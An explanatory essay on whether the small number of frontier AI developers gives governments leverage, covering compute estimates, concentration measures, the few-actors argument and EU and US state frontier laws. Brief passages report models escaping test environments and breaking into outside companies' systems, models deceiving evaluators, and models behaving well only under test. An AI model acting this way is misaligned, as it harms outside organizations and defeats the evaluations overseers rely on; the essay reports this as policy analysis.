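# Frontier concentration as a source of leverage for AI governance

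## How concentrated is frontier AI, and what does leverage mean?

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, standards, export rules and agreements between states. Much recent thinking about it starts from the fact that very few companies can build the most capable general-purpose models, and almost all of those companies are in the United States or China. According to the few-actors argument, if the gravest risks come from the most capable models, a government could perhaps handle those risks by dealing with a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone.

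The argument depends on leverage, meaning the ability to change what happens across a whole field by acting on a few of its members. Leverage over AI depends on how few firms there are and how hard it would be for others to do what they do. For example, a town can add fluoride to its drinking water by dealing with one waterworks, whereas reducing salt in home cooking would mean reaching every kitchen. But an agreement with the waterworks would change very little if each household could easily sink its own well.

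### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at the time. A frontier developer, or laboratory, is a firm able to train one. The models that qualify change as the field advances. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the frontier in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, while GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scores about 141.

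Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit an enormous body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training run in Epoch AI's public estimates, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 145 days to complete the Grok 4 run. Newer models may well have used more compute, but there is little public data on them.

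Researchers often use training compute to decide which models are at the frontier, because it can be measured and more of it has generally produced better models. In a study of training times, Epoch AI counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it was released. This kind of ranking cannot show how concentrated the field is, because it always includes five models, however far behind the sixth is. With a fixed compute threshold, the number of models that qualify grows as developers use more compute. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and the group's extrapolation gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

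### Who can train them

In late 2026 the leading AI laboratories are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American. In the October ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI models held the first five places, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 points and GPT-6 Astra on 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a smaller gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Google at 166 and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169.

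Two other American developers, Meta (through Meta Superintelligence Labs) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), have comparable computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power all five used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the computing power of a mixed fleet.

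| Developer | Models | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | Claude | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly parent company |
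| SpaceXAI | Grok | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centers |

The ranges are widest for Google and Meta because outsiders can only guess how those companies split their chips between their AI labs and the rest of the business. The figures are also a year old, and OpenAI committed to roughly tripling its compute spending in 2026. It is also unclear which companies belong on the list. Amazon now trains large models too, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that Amazon's and Microsoft's internal efforts might be quite large.

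The main developers in China are Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). They release many of their models with open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. The American leaders mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Whether the Chinese firms count as frontier developers depends on how close their models must be to the most capable ones.

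Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

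Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months over the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart reported six to seven months in October, and the British government's AI institute had found four to seven in the summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October, with most of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. One plausible reason is that developers can tune models to public tests, though the new index also covers different skills. These comparisons all leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the gap to the most capable existing model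 is probably larger.

### What a place at the frontier costs

The cost of frontier AI limits how many companies can develop it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a data center that draws one gigawatt, about half of what OpenAI's entire fleet drew at the end of 2025, costs about $38 billion up front. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reported that Anthropic has told the US securities regulator it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, most of it on infrastructure.

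The final training run, which people usually mean by the cost of a model, is a small part of such sums. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final runs behind the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. A competitor that learns from the leader which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments.

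This and the rapidly falling cost of reaching any fixed level of ability probably help explain how firms with far less money stay months rather than years behind. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's count. A large Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion and holds around 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That single site is less than a twentieth the size of OpenAI's whole fleet, as given in the table. Firms can follow closely on such a budget, but this doesn't show that they could take the lead if the leaders stopped.

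### Concentrated in what?

People who disagree about whether AI is concentrated are often talking about different things. The essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* distinguishes concentration in developing models, in providing services that run on them, and in controlling what the models do. For a regulator, it also matters who owns the computing capacity and which countries these firms are in.

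An invented industry shows the difference. Two laboratories train every frontier model, and each has half the field. They own no chips and rent from five cloud companies, each of which owns a fifth of the computing capacity. Two hundred software firms license the models and sell services to the public, in equal shares. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Development here scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, ownership of computing capacity scores 5 × 20² = 2,000, and services score 200 × 0.5² = 50. Suppose that both laboratories are in one country and each cloud company is in a different country. If we use each country's share instead of each firm's, development scores 10,000 and ownership of computing capacity still scores 2,000.

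What a government can do with this industry depends on its goal. A government that wants dangerous-capability tests before any model goes on sale has to deal with two firms, both in the same country, while one that wants sellers to protect customers' data has to inspect two hundred. The scores also don't show how much the seemingly dispersed service market depends on one laboratory. If that laboratory withdrew its licenses, half the market would lose its supply. If it had published its weights instead, it could not take them back, and the sellers could continue without it.

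The real industry is similarly uneven. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none, top the capability rankings. Use of the capacity is more dispersed than ownership. Epoch AI estimates that the five laboratories in the table together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with the rest going to, for example, smaller developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose what appears in social media feeds.

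That may change quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's capacity and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naïve illustration and doubts that the pace can last, since spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

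Concentration is harder to measure in services. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice the daily volume that OpenAI's interface for software developers handled at the end of March. The dates differ, and the OpenAI figure covers only that interface. Still, a company that trains none of the leading models can clearly serve AI on an enormous scale. Concentration by country is easier to see, since every frontier developer and close follower named here is American or Chinese.

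### The supply chain

A frontier model comes near the end of a long chain of suppliers. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced ones come from ASML in the Netherlands. Chip factories use these machines to make processors, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. Other companies design the chips, the largest being Nvidia. Google designs chips that provide around three quarters of its own computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Huawei designs China's main alternative, but it is short of the fast memory that such chips need. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply at 73 times Huawei's in 2026. Cloud companies install the chips in data centers and rent them out, laboratories train models on them, and users reach the finished model through an app, through another company's product or by downloading the weights. Each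 stage is a possible point of control, where a government can impose rules, and the number of firms varies from stage to stage.

### Power in which direction?

Control over what the models do is the most disputed kind of concentration. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* presents this control as fairly dispersed, because many users decide which tasks the models perform. In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that whoever dominates development or services can cut off access, so users have control only as long as the provider allows it. The essay's author replied that a provider depends on its customers for revenue and cannot feasibly cut them off, much as Amazon cannot feasibly take back for itself all the servers it rents out, and that contracts and law could restrict the provider further. The author also granted that the government might turn out to have had real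 control all along, since it can pass a law and nationalize the companies.

The reply is persuasive for ordinary business but weaker for the objector's case, in which AI advances so fast that a laboratory has better uses for its models than selling them. Either way, a few firms control access to the most capable models. A government that can direct those firms can affect all of their users at once, but the firms can also do this themselves, whether or not the government approves. It is therefore an open question whether having so few frontier developers gives the public power over the firms or the reverse.

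## Why would a small number of developers make regulation easier?

Written out in full, the few-actors argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The gravest new risks from AI appear first in frontier models.
2. Only a few developers can build models that pose those risks.
3. Governments can find these developers easily, and the developers have a lot to lose by breaking the rules.
4. Rules for developers also protect everyone further down the supply chain, including people who never use AI.
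5. So rules that cover a few developers can remove a large part of the gravest risk.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that few firms can build a dangerous model. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that few firms are at the frontier, which is true by definition. A model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other models. Suppose a model good enough to help an amateur make a biological weapon costs $1 billion to train today and $1 million in a few years. The frontier might be just as exclusive by then, but thousands of organizations could afford to train the dangerous model. The other premises would also be weaker, because governments would struggle to find all the new developers, and rules for the leading firms would not protect anyone from models built elsewhere.

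### How the argument was first made

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave the first full version of this argument. Its 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some of them worked for firms they proposed to regulate. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety on a large scale, such as by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

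The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons for regulating development as well as use. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Safeguards against misuse are unreliable, since users keep finding ways around them. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A regulator who waits for harmful use may have to pursue criminals and hostile governments. A developer is easier to reach, and before release it can test the model, restrict it or keep it private.

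Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, duties to register and report to the government, and, if the risks became severe enough, licenses for releasing or even training a model. They acknowledged that the plan partly relies on such models staying expensive. If millions of actors could build them instead of a handful, they wrote, governments might need to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks. The assumption was reasonable in 2023, when the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars. Another weakness is that copying a model costs almost nothing, so a model that few firms can build may still spread widely, as LLaMA did when it leaked.

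According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, treating the most advanced models separately is one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and governments have mostly agreed.

### What a regulator gains

The most obvious benefit is that a regulator would have fewer models to review. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation, in which a developer may not release a large model, or even start training it, until a regulator has approved it. American regulators already approve new aircraft and medicines before anyone can sell them. An AI regulator would need enough experts to examine every application, and *Certified Safe* cites the small number of models as a major point in the scheme's favor because reviews could be faster and more thorough.

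Regulating fewer developers would take fewer experts, who are scarce and expensive. *Certified Safe* cites a figure that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry-funded regulator under government supervision, like the body that polices American stockbrokers, and puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that price, assigning 20 engineers to each developer would cost $120 million a year for six developers and $1.2 billion for 60.

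With few developers to oversee, a regulator with a fixed budget can also inspect each one more deeply. Inspectors can't find everything that might go wrong inside a company by examining its finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a firm that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it. Another firm might fail to vet employees who could sabotage its safety systems. To find such problems, inspectors need to know the company, its staff and its records. Thomas would have examiners audit the whole process, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and test even the models that a developer uses only internally.

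Information is also easier to get. Frontier training takes huge quantities of chips and electricity, which governments can track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that the inputs to a training run have roughly predicted what the resulting model could do, so governments could prepare. The paper treats this predictability as coming to an end, and developers have found other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer. But some advantages of a small field don't depend on predicting capabilities. For instance, a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to escape a rule that applies only to big spenders. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who count five to ten American firms at the frontier, expect such evasion to be especially obvious with so few firms to watch.

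The costs of compliance also fall on firms that can afford them. The $120 million a year for supervising six developers is about 1% of Anthropic's estimated spending on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that smaller developers avoid these costs if the rules cover only the models that use the most training compute. Small firms that build products on frontier models may even benefit, if they can rely on testing that has already been done.

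Rules on the use of AI reach many more organizations than rules for frontier developers do. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that affect decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. On their reading, an employer might have had to write both documents to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They criticize the bill, and a court might have rejected such a broad reading, but even on a narrow reading the bill would have covered far more organizations than a rule for frontier developers.

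All of this assumes the government can enforce its rules. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among the laboratories does not bind them, so having few laboratories is not enough without law. Their wealth may also help them resist regulation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) calls the concentration of frontier AI in a few firms the greatest barrier to coordinated action.

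### Six developers or sixty

Suppose, for illustration, that each supervised developer has a 5% chance per year of a serious undetected breach, such as a theft of model weights, and that breaches are independent. With six developers, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With 60 developers, it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. To get back to 26%, the regulator would have to cut the risk at each developer to about 0.5%. If its staff stayed the same size, it would have to do this with a tenth as many people per developer.

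But breaches may not be independent, because developers hire from one another, use similar methods and buy from the same suppliers. The table keeps every developer's own risk at 5% and changes only how much of that risk they share.

| Assumption about breaches | Chance of at least one, 6 developers | Chance of at least one, 60 developers |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 26% | 95% |
| 2% chance of a flaw that hits every developer, with the remaining risk independent | 19% | 85% |
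| All from one shared cause | 5% | 5% |

Shared flaws make a year with no breaches more likely, but they also make it far more likely that every developer has a breach in the same year. If breaches are independent, the chance that all six developers do is 1 in 64 million. With a 2% chance of a shared flaw, it is about 1 in 50. When all the risk comes from one shared cause, having fewer developers does not reduce the chance of a breach.

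Something like this may have happened in 2026. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that helped run the tests knew this. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident and said the same company had built all four evaluations. One mistake by a supplier that works for several laboratories could affect all of them.

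According to SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*, Anthropic had started looking because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two cases don't prove a common cause, but they make it hard to assume that failures at different developers are independent. They also show an advantage of a small field, since news of one failure quickly led to the discovery of others. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes supervising the sector as a whole, partly because risks can build up at several developers at once. With six developers, a regulator could feasibly map all the suppliers and methods they share.

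The example also treats every breach as equally harmful. Suppose instead that the harm depends on how many people use the developer's models. Six developers might each serve a sixth of all users, or 60 might each serve a sixtieth. In both cases, breaches would affect an average of 5% of users a year, but with six developers they would be rarer and each would affect ten times as many people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, similarly warns that when many AI systems depend on a few infrastructure providers, governance failures could spread across them simultaneously.

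For other harms, the number of users a developer has hardly matters. If a thief needs only one copy of a model to build a weapon, a breach at a small developer is as bad as one at a large developer. The risk then depends on the expected number of breaches, which is 0.3 a year with six developers and three a year with 60.

A more realistic field might have six leaders and 54 followers with weaker models. Assume again that each has a 5% chance of a breach. If a breach at a leader does 100 times as much harm as one at a follower, the six leaders account for about 92% of the expected harm, and a regulator that ignored the followers would miss only about 8%. If a breach at a leader does only five times as much harm, the leaders account for about 36%. So the case for covering only a few developers depends heavily on how much more dangerous frontier models are than the ones just behind them.

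### Would fewer competitors be more careful?

The number of developers may also affect how they behave. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, argues that a safety-conscious company with a clear lead has room to be cautious, while companies that think they are in a race may take more risks. The post concludes that slowing AI down is easier if one company dominates each stage of production (horizontal integration) but no company controls several stages (vertical integration).

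The post describes five hypothetical companies. One makes chips, another writes operating systems, a third collects training data, a fourth trains models and a fifth adapts them for particular tasks. Any one of them could slow the others down if it became worried, because they would have no competing supplier to turn to. If a single company did all of this work, it would have no rivals to race against, but everything would depend on its judgment.

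This is plausible, but it supports having one developer rather than a few. A few developers may compete as intensely as many would. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are nearly level and in a close race. Google has its own chips and data centers, so it depends less on suppliers that might restrain it. The post is also mainly about restraint by companies, whereas a law could bind a careless developer whether or not its suppliers were worried.

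### Harm from small models and ordinary uses

Critics can object that much harm has little to do with the frontier. Scammers and people who make fake pornography can use modest models. Specialized models can also be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues themselves mention an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Small general-purpose models can also be surprisingly good. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used too little compute for a proposed California law to cover it.

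Anderljung and colleagues leave specialized models to other laws. Someone who builds a model to find poisons knows what it is for, so they are easier to hold responsible. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of models like o1-mini, since a rule that covers all of OpenAI's activities also covers its small models. That works for small models from large developers, but not for dangerous ones from anyone else.

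Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules on use cannot replace rules on development. For example, if training has made a model deceptive, its users generally cannot detect this and may be the ones it deceives. This is a good reason to regulate developers even if most everyday harm comes from ordinary uses. Regulating the leading developers is less helpful against someone who gets help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon from a model well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if such abilities spread widely, this regulation would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining models. They do support investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

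### Can a regulator tell whether a model is safe?

A regulator with only six developers to watch still has to judge their models, which may be the harder part of the job. *Certified Safe* grades twelve obstacles to approval regulation as "shallow", "deep" or, where nobody can yet tell which, "blurry". It considers having many firms to regulate a shallow obstacle, because frontier training costs so much that few firms can do it. The deep obstacles include writing a list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, and showing that a model meets them. The small number of developers therefore mostly helps with a problem that *Certified Safe* already considers manageable.

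Nobody has a list of safety rules for AI comparable to the American rules for large passenger planes, which contain thousands of specific conditions. One requires that a flight attendant be able to get into the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. The ways an AI model could cause a disaster are much less well understood. Drug regulators can estimate many risks from decades of data on earlier medicines. Having few AI developers may even be a disadvantage here, since they release only a few models each year and so produce little experience to learn from.

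Companies can also cheat. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million cars that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned the truth in August 2015 from an employee who defied his supervisors. A handful of large companies make most of the world's cars, but that did not prevent the fraud. An AI model might mislead inspectors even if the company is honest. *Certified Safe* cites experiments in which language models deceived their evaluators.

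Koonin (2026), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate AI's domestic applications but sees a verification problem in regulating frontier development. This is nearly the opposite of the argument that frontier AI is easier to regulate because few developers build it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also describes existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks, but does not accept this as an excuse for inaction.

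Supporters of the few-actors argument can reply that a small field makes it easier to learn how to judge models. Inspectors can spend months on a single model, and once they have a good test for one developer they can use it at the other five. How much this helps depends on why breaches go undetected. If the 5% in the example comes from overworked inspectors, assigning ten times as many people to each developer should reduce it, because they would have a good chance of noticing badly guarded weights or a skipped test. But if a model behaves well in every test anyone has thought of and badly afterwards, extra inspectors will help only if they can invent a better test.

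## How do laws single out the largest developers?

A government that wants to regulate only the leading developers has to define them in law. A list of company names would soon be out of date, so legislators write a test, called a trigger, that determines which companies or models the law covers. The main candidates for the trigger are the compute used to train a model, the company's size and the model's tested capabilities.

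### What each trigger catches and misses

A compute threshold imposes duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they can tell before training whether the law will apply to them. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger, so a threshold misses small models with dangerous skills and covers large models that turn out to be harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing in 2025, knew of no research showing that models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual American threshold, were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of that number simply wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

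A size test applies to companies above a set level of revenue or spending. It exempts startups, and regulators can check it using financial accounts. A revenue test alone would cover every large company that does even a little AI work, so American states combine it with a compute threshold. A size test also misses any small company that builds a dangerous model.

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon. This trigger is the closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to use. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which test results should cause concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a trigger gives developers a reason not to test, because a developer comes under the law only if it looks for dangerous abilities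 and finds them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", which it identifies by both capability and compute. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a model belongs in this class if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The paper predicts that this presumption will matter most in practice, because the Commission can't evaluate every general-purpose model and needs some way to choose among them. GPT-4 already qualifies, although a small, cheap model from 2025 outscores it.

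Developers of these models have to evaluate the risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents and what they did in response. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since that date, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

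The Commission started using these powers quickly. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September, after the incidents in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, a Commission spokesman told developers to get their house in order. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the spokesman also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). So far it seems to have relied on questions rather than fines.

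Because there are so few developers, the Commission can question each of them directly, but it still has to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers, and the laws share nearly all their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Any company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid the revenue test by moving its sales into a subsidiary.

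California's SB 53 came first. The law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping human control.

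Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and manage the models they use internally. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

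New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, combining 10²⁶ operations with more than $100 million in computing costs. The final version adopted California's definitions instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps a few stricter rules. For example, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. That regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

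Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

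| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Further duties for large developers | None | Ownership statement every two years; share of costs | Yearly ownership statement; share of costs; yearly audit |
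| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's estimated spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to $1 million about every 15 minutes. A developer could break several rules at once, and bad publicity may deter it more than the fine, but the EU's fine of 3% of turnover is a much stronger deterrent. The main penalty clauses in all three states also apply only to large developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has to report incidents, but these clauses set no fine if it doesn't.

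The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, Anthropic would not have had to report when its models reached real organizations' systems, since nobody was hurt and the cause was a misconfiguration. A regulator that relied on these reports could miss the near-accidents it would most like to learn from.

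### Federal law and the attempt to override the states

As of December 2026, the United States still has no federal statute of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), specifically laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it. In July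 a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

Neither proposal appears to have become law. In September, McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but did not expect a quick result. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

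The state laws therefore stand for now. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. This is the kind of leverage the few-actors argument predicts, since three states can affect the whole country by regulating a few companies. The leverage is fragile, however, because Congress could override the state laws. A three-year override passed early in 2027, for example, might delay the start of Illinois's audits from 2028 to 2030.

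California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. Illinois has a similar provision for its whole law, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

### Two ways a compute threshold goes wrong

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as developers spend more on training. Epoch AI expects roughly 30 models above the American threshold by the start of 2027, and all of them would also exceed the EU's, which is ten times lower. Better algorithms tend to reduce the number of models above a threshold, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

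The 30 models come from fewer than 30 companies, since the leaders each release several. But as training at this scale becomes ordinary, a threshold meant for the frontier will include companies well behind it, and regulators would lose much of the benefit of having few companies to oversee. The revenue test in the American states limits how many companies are covered, but only for now. It counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI, so an established retailer or carmaker would count as large as soon as it trained a big enough model.

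The opposite problem is that a model can gain abilities without much more training compute. Developers of older models used most of their compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems, and let finished models reason for longer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued early in 2025 that these methods were replacing larger pretraining runs as the main source of progress, partly because of a shortage of text. The paper cited an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models already used around 15 trillion.

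Total training compute has continued to rise since then, so many leading models still exceed the American threshold. But counting the compute used after pretraining matters more than it used to. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining once took about 99% of a model's training compute, but that by 2025 observers put the later stages at 10% to 20%. Suppose pretraining takes 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If later stages make up 10% of the total, the total is about 9.4 × 10²⁵ and the model stays below the American threshold. If they make up 20%, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

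Even a careful definition leaves some cases unsettled. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and it is unclear whether the compute for this counts. It is also unclear how to count a run that fails halfway and restarts, or a model that keeps learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will answer such questions differently and that companies will count their compute in ways that keep them just below the threshold. They also point out that hundreds of small models working together, each below the threshold, may be as dangerous as one large model.

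All three state laws count the compute for reinforcement learning and other later training, which addresses part of the objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. They don't count the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, which would be hard to include because it depends on what customers ask and how long they let the model work.

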